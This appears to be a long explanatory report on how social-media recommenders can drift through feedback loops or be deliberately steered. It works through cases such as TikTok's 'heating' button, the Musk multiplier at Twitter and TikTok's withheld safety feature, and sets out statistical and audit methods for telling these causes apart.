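Folk theories affect the feedback loop because people act on them. Bucher (2016) argued that the "algorithmic imaginary", the way people imagine and experience algorithms, helps shape Facebook's algorithm.

Eslami and colleagues contacted their participants again two to six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 21 had started trying to control what they saw. Some liked fewer posts because of the consequences for their feeds, while others liked more to keep seeing a friend's posts. A few tried to get their own posts into more of their friends' feeds, for instance by liking them. After learning about the filter, 24 of the 30 were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before, but one person felt "lied to" and stopped using Facebook.

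People also act on wrong theories. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. The pictures were prominent because other users liked them, so those who blocked the mothers had mistaken the result of a feedback loop for their friends' behaviour.

Such tactics make engagement a poorer measure of interest, because a recommender that counts likes as signs of interest also counts the ones users meant as instructions. Complaints can backfire in the same way. A viewer who comments on a sad video to ask why TikTok keeps showing such videos gives the system another comment to learn from. Creators could also reinforce the loop by withdrawing. If those who believe that a platform buries political posts stop making them, feeds will contain fewer such posts, and other users may take the shortage as further proof that the platform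 buries them.

Some users try to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other users' feeds. Users have also organised campaigns to boost creators whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses, including marginalised authors in TikTok's book communities.

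Fedorova and colleagues model how such a campaign could work. Most users in the model like popular items and a minority likes niche ones. The recommender can learn only the strongest patterns in people's reactions, so it misses the minority's tastes and shows them popular items too. If enough people from the majority deliberately engage with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to learn, and it starts to show the item to those who want it. If the campaigners overdo this, the recommender will treat them as part of the minority. The researchers prove that, within these limits, some users get better recommendations and none get worse ones.

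In this model, the niche item is missing because the recommender has explored too little to learn who wants it, not because anyone suppresses it on purpose. A campaign against deliberate suppression can therefore succeed even when there was none, and its participants could easily take that success as proof that they were right.

The researchers also simulated a campaign with reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They added niche titles to the histories of 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. A recommender trained on the altered data served niche readers significantly better and lost very little accuracy overall, though few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of readers. In the theoretical model, a platform that aims for engagement also benefits, because the campaigners engage more than they otherwise would.

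## When have platforms intervened on purpose, and how did it come out?

TikTok staff can select a video and have the app show it to more people, which they call heating. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed the practice in January 2023. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* notes that Forbes drew on company sources and internal documents. TikTok then confirmed that it promotes some videos.

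The main reasons seem to have been commercial. According to Tubefilter (2023), heating helped TikTok woo brands and influencers, who are presumably keener to post where their videos do well. A TikTok spokesperson said the aim was to "help diversify the content experience" and to introduce celebrities and emerging creators. Some employees also heated their own accounts and those of their spouses, which was deliberate steering too, but for their own benefit and not the company's.

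TikTok's spokesperson said that content promoted in the US made up about 0.002 percent of videos in For You feeds, but the company's internal playbook put heated videos at 1 to 2 percent of daily video views, according to TheWrap. Both could be true if TikTok calculated the spokesperson's figure by counting each video once, however many people saw it. In that case, the average heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video on the app. If the spokesperson meant a share of all views, the figures conflict, unless they cover different countries or periods.

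If heated videos make up 1 to 2 percent of views, someone who watches 200 videos a day would see two to four of them. In December 2022 TikTok had announced a pop-up panel that would explain each recommendation, but Gizmodo noticed that the announcement didn't mention heating. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step", and that platforms sometimes avoid clear labels because "transparency allows for criticism".

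Heating can also start a feedback loop if the system doesn't correct for the extra showings. A heated video could then keep spreading after staff stop promoting it, and its later recommendations would result partly from an employee's decision and partly from ordinary ranking.

A national security case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, provided more detail. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. The court's opinion describes heating and its opposite, "filtering", as serving TikTok's "commercial or other goals". TikTok told the court that a person reviews every video before promotion, and that reviewers in the US handle videos promoted there. It said that filtering follows "a set of rules to filter out and disperse certain content". TikTok has therefore acknowledged that it demotes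 content by rule, but "certain content" could mean anything from repeated sounds to political topics.

### A multiplier for one account

In February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, his post about the Super Bowl got just over 9.1 million impressions, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports, based on interviews and internal documents, that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers, and that his deputies warned engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

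The engineers considered some innocent explanations. Musk's reach might have fallen because many people had blocked or muted him. By some internal estimates, his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have under Twitter's own rules, so there may have been a real fault. Musk had recently fired an engineer who told him that views were falling partly because people had lost interest.

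By Monday afternoon the engineers had exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and from the rules that stop one account flooding a feed, and had multiplied his scores by 1,000. Staff called this the "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. When people opened the app, they saw a dozen or more of his posts and replies, whether or not they followed him.

Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 does not multiply its audience by 1,000, because the score only determines where the post ranks. In the earlier ranking example, the cat video scored 1.4 and the sad video scored 2.6. Doubling the cat video's score to 2.8 puts it first, and so does multiplying it by 1,000. Platformer reported the next day that the factor was now below 1,000, but a much smaller one could have kept Musk's posts at the top of most feeds. The exemption from the flooding rules may have mattered as much, because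 it let his posts take more than one place in a feed.

Musk acknowledged the flood of his posts with a joke and promised "adjustments", but he did not quite confirm the multiplier. The evidence for the multiplier comes from Platformer's sources and documents. His impression counts would have been weak evidence, because they had ranged from under 8 million to over 118 million per post within the same month.

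This clearly counts as steering under the rough test. The engineers changed the ranking because Musk was unhappy that Biden's post had outperformed his.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In the next case, which is almost the reverse, people at TikTok decided not to correct a feed. In 2021 the company developed changes to its recommender to stop it from repeatedly showing people videos about subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. That December it announced it was testing ways to avoid clusters of videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. It did not say that it would withhold the changes from some users to see how much they reduced use of the app.

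*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok switched off a safeguard for 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people at the time, including minors. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the experiment on August 4, 2026, from a confidential TikTok document written in March 2023.

TikTok called the experiment a "backtest", in which a company gives a change to most users and keeps a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version to measure the difference. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would reduce use. The document describes the decision as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to tell how the change affected the number of people who opened the app each day. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

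TikTok randomly assigned the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, to the holdout group on January 25, 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok reviewed the account in 2023, after Businessweek had asked the company about teen safety. Of the 7,563 videos from the last two weeks of his life, about 540 a day, reviewers found that 73 percent had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10 percent did break them.

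The experiment explains only part of this. TikTok's rules applied to users both inside and outside the holdout group, so the videos that broke those rules suggest a moderation failure. The safeguard was meant for the larger share of the videos, which TikTok permits individually but considered potentially harmful in quantity.

### Why this was not a choice of content

Nobody at TikTok is known to have picked sad videos for this account or any other in the holdout group. The group's recommender lacked the new safeguard, and a member who watched cooking videos would presumably have been shown more of them. TikTok chose these users at random, not for their interests.

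TikTok did choose to leave the loop uncorrected for them after building a correction. It had also been warned of the risk. In a 2026 letter on the U.S. Senate website, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal point out that their subcommittee had questioned TikTok about "rabbit holes" of harmful material in October 2021, three months before the account entered the test. Only the internal document showed that TikTok knew about the narrowing it left in place.

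The safeguard was deliberate steering because it made particular themes appear less often. TikTok steered the feeds of 90 percent of users this way, and the complaint is that it did not do so for everyone.

TikTok gave the safeguard to nine in ten users and left the other tenth without it. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary at Pixel Envy, calls this split odd, since Google first tries a new feature on a small group, and suggests that TikTok already had a hunch that the change was promising. The split is less odd for a backtest, which usually begins after a company has decided to release a change. TikTok could be defended on the grounds that any gradual release leaves some people without the new version for a while, but this defence is weaker for a backtest, because TikTok was no longer deciding whether the safeguard was fit for users.

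The size of the group is also hard to justify. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day. With 15 million people in the holdout group and 135 million outside it, TikTok could measure a difference in that share to within about 0.03 percentage points. With 1.5 million in the group, the margin would be about 0.08 points, still small enough to detect a fall from 50 to 49.8 percent. TikTok's reviewers later recommended a group of less than 1 percent and a seven-day test. Shortening the test would have lost more information than shrinking the group, because a change in people's habits can take months to appear.

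The reviewers noted that even a 1 percent group would leave "at least 1.8 million US users" without the safeguard. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but did not know about the test, told Bloomberg that the test should also have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not directly address those criticisms.

### What the records establish about cause

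The records bear on two questions. One is whether the missing safeguard changed what the account received. TikTok's reviewers blamed the experiment for what they called an "onslaught" of dark content, and such an admission from the company is strong evidence. It doesn't show how much the safeguard would have removed. The senators asked TikTok for a comparison of the holdout group with other users, which would give the average reduction but not what this one account would have received with the safeguard.

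The other question is whether the feed contributed to his death. Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* reproduces a passage in which the reviewers wrote that the account "fell into a filter bubble" of repetitive content about suicide, self-harm and depressive topics, "particularly leading up to the date of his suicide". There, they describe when he saw the videos but make no claim about their effect. Blackburn went further, speaking of a happy boy without mental health issues and of what the videos "did to this child". In written answers to Congress in May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok said it did not believe its app had led any user to suicide.

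Neither statement follows from the viewing record. Distress can lead someone to watch such videos, and watching them can deepen distress, but the two can't be told apart from one person's history. The courts haven't settled the question either. His parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. An appeal was pending when Bloomberg published its report.

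A randomised test on millions of people could have produced good evidence of how the safeguard affected wellbeing, if TikTok had surveyed both groups. The concern stated in the document was the effect on daily users and "core metrics". The senators asked for every metric TikTok used.

### TikTok's response and the senators' deadline

TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that its "hearts break for any family that experienced a tragic loss". It said the 2022 test was routine and that it had since refined its testing.

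In a letter dated August 19, 2026, the senators called the decision "depraved" and asked 13 questions, with answers due by September 1. They requested the unredacted document, the names of everyone who had approved or known of the test, the number of minors in each group, and a list of every US experiment since 2019 in which TikTok had withheld a safety feature. They also asked whether TikTok still runs such tests on minors.

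On August 27, before the deadline, TikTok pulled out of a different meeting with Congress, a House roundtable on how its new US company protects the algorithm from Chinese influence. It had agreed to send its chief security officer. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said TikTok gave child-safety litigation as its reason, and he objected that no part of the roundtable was meant to be about children (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*).

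News 12's *Sen. Blumenthal demands answers from TikTok* (2026) reported on September 2, the day after the deadline, that Blumenthal was still demanding answers. Three days later, Bloomberg Businessweek was making the document public. Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), on a Greek news site, described it as the confidential document that TikTok did not want two senators to see. That suggests TikTok had resisted handing it over, but it is unclear whether the company has answered any of the other questions.

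Congress was already considering a law relevant to such tests. On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously advanced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. Blackburn, who co-wrote it, believes this duty would help prevent similar experiments. The House passed a related bill in June that does not include this duty.

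### What court disclosure has added

TikTok handed over the document in litigation against the large social media companies, and a court sealed it. The public learned of it because Bloomberg obtained it. An earlier set of records came out by accident after states sued TikTok in October 2024 over its effects on young people, following an investigation of more than two years by 14 attorneys general. Michigan Public (2024) reports that anyone could read blacked-out passages in Kentucky's filing by copying them into another document.

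Those passages quoted internal messages and presentations. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) report in *States probed TikTok for years* that the passages show TikTok was unconcerned about harm to teenagers, although its own research had validated many of the concerns. Blackburn and Blumenthal say the passages also indicated that executives knew some safety tools were ineffective but valued them as talking points.

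More records surfaced in October 2026. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes employees' warnings about minors in sexual content and teenagers using loopholes to get around age restrictions. One executive wrote of "fighting about fixing this for months" with colleagues who didn't think the harms were severe enough. These warnings concern moderation and account controls, so they are not evidence about ranking. They do show that a court record can establish what people at a company knew, which data from the feed cannot.

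Such records need careful reading, because lawyers quote the passages that help their case, and a damning message from one employee may not reflect what the company decided. What becomes public also depends on what the lawsuits are about, so recent cases have revealed a good deal about child safety and much less about politics. Disclosure is also slow. The public learned of TikTok's holdout group more than four years after the test began. Companies can also settle before their records come out at trial, as TikTok did just before a California trial in which a jury found YouTube and Instagram negligent.

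### What X's published code can and cannot settle

X, by contrast, has published much of its code voluntarily. When it first did so in 2023, as Twitter, Musk promised that it would release "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks, according to DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*. At least part of that took more than three years. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X released code that affects whether a post is visible in the For You feed.

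Published code can reveal a policy term. Bekavac and Mayer could report the exact boosts for authors with a paid checkmark because the 2023 release included the multipliers, so they didn't need test accounts or statistics to establish that someone had written the rule. The August 2026 release should also reveal rules that hide posts or reduce their reach.

X also released a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. It can help creators whose views have fallen tell whether they were penalized or their audience lost interest. In the earlier example of 312 users with falling engagement, the 18 with restricted accounts would see a label, provided the restriction was applied through one, and the other 294 would see none.

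The absence of a label doesn't rule out a restriction, because users have to trust that X displays every label it applies. An unlabelled post can also reach few people because the model predicts little engagement, which doesn't produce a label. Users who do see a label know that the post is restricted, but may still not know why. The code may not show the reason either, since it can specify what happens to posts marked as low quality but leave a classifier or an employee to decide which posts to mark.

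The ranking code explains less of a ranking when a trained model determines more of it. X has removed its hand-built features and relies on the model to estimate relevance, so a ranking depends mostly on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. (These are separate from the weights that X sets for likes and replies.) Suppose staff want fewer people to see videos by counsellors. The system has shown these videos 1,000 times and recorded 100 likes, so it predicts a 10 percent chance of a like. If staff delete 90 of those likes from the training data, it will learn to predict about 1 percent. The ranking code would not change, and no line in it would mention counsellors.

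Outsiders also lack proof that the published code is what X's servers run. Twitter's engineers installed the multiplier for Musk's posts in less than a day and could have removed it as quickly. A release shows the rules at only one moment, so it could miss temporary interventions such as the emergency measures Meta took in 2020. Field experiments on X avoid this problem because they measure what the system shows people.

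Ruling out a hidden policy term would therefore require the code, the model's weights, a record of the training data and a way to verify what is running. An arrangement at TikTok came closer to this than any public release. The software company Oracle hosted the US version of the app and had full access to the source code, and Oracle and a separate US subsidiary of TikTok both reviewed updates. According to the D.C. Circuit, the US government still found TikTok's proposals inadequate because some data on Americans would continue to flow to China, ByteDance would keep control over operations, and officials neither trusted the companies to comply nor had the visibility and resources to check.

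Most of those objections are about ownership and trust, so they don't prove that inspection can't work. But the last one applies to any inspector. TikTok says its global team "continually" develops the recommender, so a reviewer who approves one version has to start again with the next.

### Researchers' access under EU law

Journalists, courts and the companies themselves revealed these cases. The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers more regular access to platform data. Article 40, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, lets researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 29, 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data.

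Researchers apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or to public debate, or the measures platforms take against those risks. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.

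The European Commission's rules for these applications give examples of what researchers may request, including records of what users saw, the data behind recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions on different users. A researcher could therefore ask for the results of a holdout test much like TikTok's. Those results would be much more informative than test accounts, which can show that a feed is narrow but not whether the platform had a correction and withheld it.

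Limits on researchers' right to platform data make it harder to establish whether a platform acted on purpose. Researchers must specify the data they want, which is difficult if they don't know that an experiment took place. They get data for a defined project and have no general right to search employees' messages for a motive. Regulators have wider powers and can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

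Platforms have been slow to provide even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain this data. That December it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access. The law also limits data access to research on risks in the EU. TikTok withheld its safeguard from users in the United States, so a European researcher would have had to show that a test on Americans had some bearing on those risks.

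## What evidence could tell a feedback loop from steering?

Outsiders rarely have a leaked document or a court filing about the pattern they want to explain. Usually they have only the feed, and the formula for the ranking score shows why that isn't enough. In its simplest form:

score = predicted engagement + policy term

An item with a prediction of 5 and a policy term of 1 scores 6, and so does an item with a prediction of 6 and no policy term. Raising any prediction and lowering the policy term by the same amount changes neither the score nor the feed. Exposure data therefore don't identify the policy term, because even an unlimited amount would fit many different values for it, including zero.

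In the earlier two-topic example, a hidden boost had the same effect as a real preference. A boost can also override a real preference. Suppose Ana engages with 60 percent of sad videos and 62.5 percent of cat videos, and the platform doesn't interfere. Ben engages with 60 percent of sad videos and 50 percent of cat videos, but the platform secretly raises his count of cat engagements by 25 percent. Since 50 × 1.25 = 62.5, the odds of a cat video grow by a factor of 62.5/60, or about 1.04, each round for both of them. Both feeds are 60 percent cats after 10 rounds and 69 percent after 20, even though Ben prefers sad videos.

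Ben's records would help, because they show a feed moving towards the topic he engages with less. But as Chaney and colleagues note, it is hard to tell which interactions come from users' true preferences and which from earlier recommendations. If months of promoted cat videos made Ben like them, his records would come to look like Ana's.

The two parts of the score also don't correspond neatly to innocent and deliberate causes. Staff can steer the feed by deleting likes from the training data, which changes the predictions, and any steering the model learned would affect the predictions too. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that X's political biases are no longer written in its source code but built into its model, which learned to favour posts that attract a lot of attention. If so, X's feed could have a strong political lean even if the policy term were zero.

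### What each cause predicts

To separate the causes, researchers have to hold one part of the score constant or measure it independently. The table lists six ways to try this, each with an innocent explanation that would still be possible even if the result pointed to steering.

| Test | Feedback loop predicts | Steering predicts | Innocent explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the user's behaviour | The feed follows the new behaviour | The promoted topic gets more than the behaviour earns | Exploration, or old behaviour that still counts |
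| Run mirrored accounts | Mirror-image feeds | Both feeds lean towards the promoted topic | Patterns learned from other users |
| Look for sudden shifts while behaviour stays the same | Smooth drift | A break when the rule starts or stops | A routine update, a news event, or a change in other users' behaviour |
| Account for engagement | No skew remains | The promoted topic still gets more exposure | Signals the researcher can't see, prediction errors, or a rule unrelated to the topic |
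| Train a ranker only on engagement | It reproduces the skew | It produces less skew | The ranker lacks data that the real system has |
| Compare unrelated topics | Topics with similar engagement fare alike | Only the promoted topic gains | An unmeasured difference in that topic's audience |

Changing users' behaviour helps tell a feedback loop from steering only if researchers choose the right change. If Ana and Ben both halve their engagement with cats, their rates fall to 31.25 and 25 percent, but the boost raises Ben's to 31.25 percent, so their feeds still match. A script that engages with exactly half of each topic works better, because its mix of videos changes only if there is a boost, which raises the odds of a cat video by 25 percent every round.

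The script could also ignore cat videos completely. A boost that multiplies engagement would then have no engagement to multiply, so the cat videos would disappear. A rule that reserved a tenth of the feed for cat videos would keep them there, but so would the exploration in the earlier example, which guarantees each topic a tenth. Researchers could tell these two apart by running another account that ignores sad videos. Exploration would still fill a tenth of that feed with sad videos, while the rule for cat videos would let them disappear.

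Mirrored accounts behave the same way but with the topics swapped. One account engages with 60 percent of sad videos and 50 percent of cat videos, and its mirror does the reverse. Without a boost, after ten rounds the first account's feed is 86 percent sad videos and its mirror's is 86 percent cat videos. With the 25 percent boost for cats, the first account's feed is 60 percent cat videos and its mirror's is 98 percent.

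But the system's predictions for each account also depend on what it has learned from other users. Suppose there is no boost, and the system predicts an account's engagement with each topic by averaging the account's own rate with the rate for all users, which is 50 percent for sad videos and 70 percent for cat videos. Each round, it multiplies each topic's share of the feed by that prediction. After ten rounds, the two feeds are 70 and 93 percent cats, which is lopsided in much the same way as the steered result.

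Researchers can also keep an account's behaviour the same and vary its visible attributes. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) models a platform as an unknown rule that chooses content based on an account's visible attributes and history. The paper points out that most audits compare accounts that differ in both, so they can't separate the platform's response to a user's attributes from its response to their behaviour. The researchers instead have an AI agent run several accounts according to one fixed description of a person, while varying a single visible attribute, such as age.

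This isolates the effect of the attribute, including any early difference that the loop later magnifies, but it doesn't explain why the effect occurs. If real 55-year-olds watch more cat videos than 25-year-olds do, a system that has learned this will show more cat videos to an account with a stated age of 55, even if nobody wrote a rule about age.

The timing of a change is another kind of evidence. In the original example, the feed is 86 percent sad after ten rounds. If the platform then switches on the 25 percent boost for cats, the sad share starts to fall and reaches about 80 percent ten rounds later. The viewer's behavior hasn't changed, and the two-topic loop could not have changed direction by itself.

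Real systems can change direction for many other reasons. Bekavac and Mayer cite Elon Musk's March 2023 statement that Twitter's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. At that pace, some update will fall close to any date a suspicious user picks. They also found that settings in X's code can differ between experiment groups, so one person's feed might shift because X moved them to another group. The test can also miss steering, since a boost that was on from the beginning causes no break.

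### Skew that engagement doesn't explain

The result of comparing topics with equal engagement depends on what the platform counts as engagement. X published its engagement weights in August 2026, and copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Suppose 100 showings of a cat video bring 10 likes, while 100 showings of a sad video bring 5 likes and one copied link. If X then shows the sad video more, a researcher who sees only likes would conclude that X favours the less engaging video, even though X's weights give the sad video 45 points and the cat video 10.

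Some policy terms also affect a topic's exposure without being about the topic. By default, the X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. A topic that spreads mainly through strangers' replies would get less exposure than it would from engagement alone. X's choice to favour accounts that people follow is a kind of steering, but it isn't evidence that anyone at X objected to the topic.

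A harder problem is confounding, where an unmeasured factor influences both what people see and how they react. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) gives the example of a user's socio-economic status, and shows that one widely used correction can't reliably recover people's preferences in such cases. Platforms can have this problem even with data they record. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that ordinary practices, such as dividing a system into separate modules, lead it to ignore relevant information. Its predictions can then be wrong in a consistent direction. An outsider who measured engagement perfectly would find that some topic got more exposure than its engagement justified, and could mistake the error for a deliberate policy.

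Better logs could remove part of this uncertainty. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that for each item shown, a platform should also record one it could have shown instead, along with the relative probability of the two. Because the choice between them was random, researchers can compare how people react to each kind of content even if hidden factors influenced which pair came up. They could then compare exposure with a more reliable estimate of engagement. The estimate covers cat videos as the algorithm selects them, so if those tend to be short, it includes the effect of their length.

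Another approach is to build a ranker with no policy term and see whether it produces the same skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, trained such a ranker on likes and retweets from volunteers' Twitter timelines. It favoured right-wing politicians across all their simulated French users. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, had found a similar lean on Twitter itself in most of the countries they studied.

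The simulation makes the innocent explanation more plausible, because it shows that predicted engagement alone can produce the lean. It doesn't show that engagement was the cause on Twitter, where a policy term could also have contributed. Twitter's past choices may also have influenced the ranker, since one of its inputs was the author's follower count, which earlier promotion could have raised. Chaney and colleagues add that when researchers evaluate recommenders on data shaped by an earlier system, the results favour recommenders that resemble that system.

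If a simulated ranker produces less skew than the real platform, the difference isn't strong evidence of steering. Amplification in the simulation was generally smaller than on Twitter, but the simulation left out posts from strangers and used only likes and retweets as signals, which could explain the difference.

Repeating a test on unrelated topics can show whether it is measuring the wrong thing. Ibrahim and Girmay recount that a report inferred suppression from a comparison of hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, and that its critics responded with placebo hashtags, which cover subjects that nobody suspects the platform of suppressing. If the same comparison shows gaps for cooking and football as large as those for politics, the gaps probably reflect some general difference between the two apps.

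Researchers should name the suspected topic before they look at the data. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each topic and they try 20 independent topics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

### How far a test should move a belief

How much a positive result should change someone's mind depends on how often an unsteered system would produce the same result. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a platform secretly promotes cat videos, and imagine 100 such platforms, of which 20 do. A simple count finds a skew towards cats on 90 percent of the steered platforms and 60 percent of the others, which makes 18 and 48. Only 18 of the 66 platforms with a skew are steered:

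0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Now suppose a better test finds a skew on 90 percent of the steered platforms but only 5 percent of the others. Out of 100 platforms, it would flag 18 that are steered and 4 that aren't, so a positive result raises the probability of steering from 20 percent to about 82 percent. Both tests catch steering equally often, so the improvement comes entirely from ruling out innocent explanations.

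Even with more data, a simple count would be weak evidence of steering. A million extra videos could make researchers nearly certain that the skew was real, but 60 percent of unsteered platforms would still have one.

A second test adds less evidence if it can go wrong for the same reason as the first. If two tests each find a skew on 90 percent of steered platforms and 30 percent of others, one positive result raises the probability of steering from 20 to 43 percent. A second positive result raises it to 69 percent if the tests' false alarms are unrelated, but leaves it at 43 percent if both tests give false alarms whenever other users love cats.

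Negative results also need careful interpretation. If the better test finds no skew, the probability of steering falls from 20 percent to under 3 percent. But the test might detect a mild boost only 30 percent of the time, in which case the probability falls only to about 16 percent.

People who start from different beliefs can reasonably disagree after seeing the same evidence. A positive result on the better test would raise one person's estimate from 2 to 27 percent and another's from 60 to 96 percent.

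In practice, the false-alarm rate is the least reliable number, because nobody has a set of platforms known to be free of steering to measure it on. Researchers have to estimate it from simulations and placebo topics. They can easily report that a skew is statistically significant without estimating this rate.

### Skew, cause and intention

People arguing about feeds often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that exposure is skewed, that the platform's system causes the skew, and that someone intended it.

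To show that exposure is skewed, researchers need a count of what users were shown and a baseline to compare it with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes algorithmic amplification as extra reach compared with "some other neutral baseline", but people can disagree about what is neutral. Suppose cats make up 50 percent of all videos on a platform, 70 percent of those from accounts a user follows, and 60 percent of that user's feed. The feed shows too many cats compared with the whole platform, but too few compared with the accounts the user follows. Researchers often use a chronological feed as the baseline, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that it favours people who post frequently.

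To show that the system causes the skew, researchers have to change the system while keeping the groups of users comparable, ideally by assigning them at random. Huszár and colleagues could make this comparison because Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. They did not determine which mechanism produced the political lean.

Proof of this kind is compatible with both a feedback loop and steering. Ranking caused both Ana's and Ben's feeds to become 69 percent cats. In a real example from advertising, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that a platform's machine learning can show an ad disproportionately to some demographic groups even when the advertiser chose neutral targeting.

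Intention is a fact about people, so the best evidence for it is what they wrote, said or put into code. The contents of a feed can also be evidence for or against intention, but some features that seem suspicious are weak evidence. For example, an engagement-based algorithm can pick posts that users don't want, even if nobody is deliberately promoting those posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that such an algorithm picked for them.

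Someone can also deliberately try to steer a feed without skewing it. In the earlier ranking example, the sad video scored 2.6 and the cat video 1.4. If an employee secretly gave the cat video a bonus of 1.0, it would score 2.4 and still come second. The order of the two videos would not change, so nobody could detect the bonus from it.

A platform can have the means to steer without using it. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code can label posts as left, right or neutral and record how many of each a user received. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the released code contradicts this. Regulators have good reason to ask how X uses the label, because it would make a political boost easy to add, but the label isn't evidence that X has added one.

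## What can test accounts show about a platform's leanings?

Outsiders can use test accounts to look for a political lean without a platform's help. Researchers create accounts with similar profiles, then train one group on one party's content and the other on its rival's. They scroll every account's feed in the same way, record what the platform recommends, label the recommendations by party, and compare the groups.

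The two groups of test accounts should be trained in the same way, except that the videos they watch lean in opposite directions. If one group watches more videos than the other, or videos by better-known people, any difference between their feeds could come from that. Each group also needs several accounts, because even two accounts with identical training receive somewhat different feeds by chance. A difference between the groups is evidence only if it is clearly larger than the differences within each group.

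### TikTok before the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that ran for 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. Every week, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They trained nine accounts on Democratic videos and nine on Republican videos, and left three untrained. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from eight channels aligned with its party. After a pause, it spent the rest of the week watching ten videos an hour from its For You feed, for up to ten seconds each.

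Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because TikTok suspended some accounts and others lost their internet connection. The usable runs received about 284,000 recommendations between April and November 2024. The study's preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of about 394,000 videos viewed, which includes the training videos.

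Three language models labelled each video from its transcript, and the majority label was used. In a sample of 500 transcripts, the majority label for party stance matched that of human annotators 96 percent of the time. But only 23 percent of the unique videos TikTok recommended had a transcript, and according to the preprint only 4,379 of those took a side. The comparison between the parties therefore rests on about 2.5 percent of the unique videos. The researchers checked a sample of videos without transcripts and found less political content, but with a similar partisan mix.

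On balance, each group's feed favoured its own party, and increasingly so as the election approached. But own-party content made up a larger share of the feed for Republican accounts than for Democratic ones, by about 11.5 percentage points (11.8 in the preprint's summary), and this gap appeared in all three states. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 points more content from the opposing side. They received 27 percent of TikTok's recommendations of Donald Trump's own videos, while Republican accounts received 15 percent of its recommendations of Kamala Harris's.

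### What likes and views can rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the Republican skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models of a feed that picks videos according to public metrics such as likes, views, shares, comments and followers. None produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most produced a Democratic skew. The gap also remained in a regression that adjusted for these metrics.

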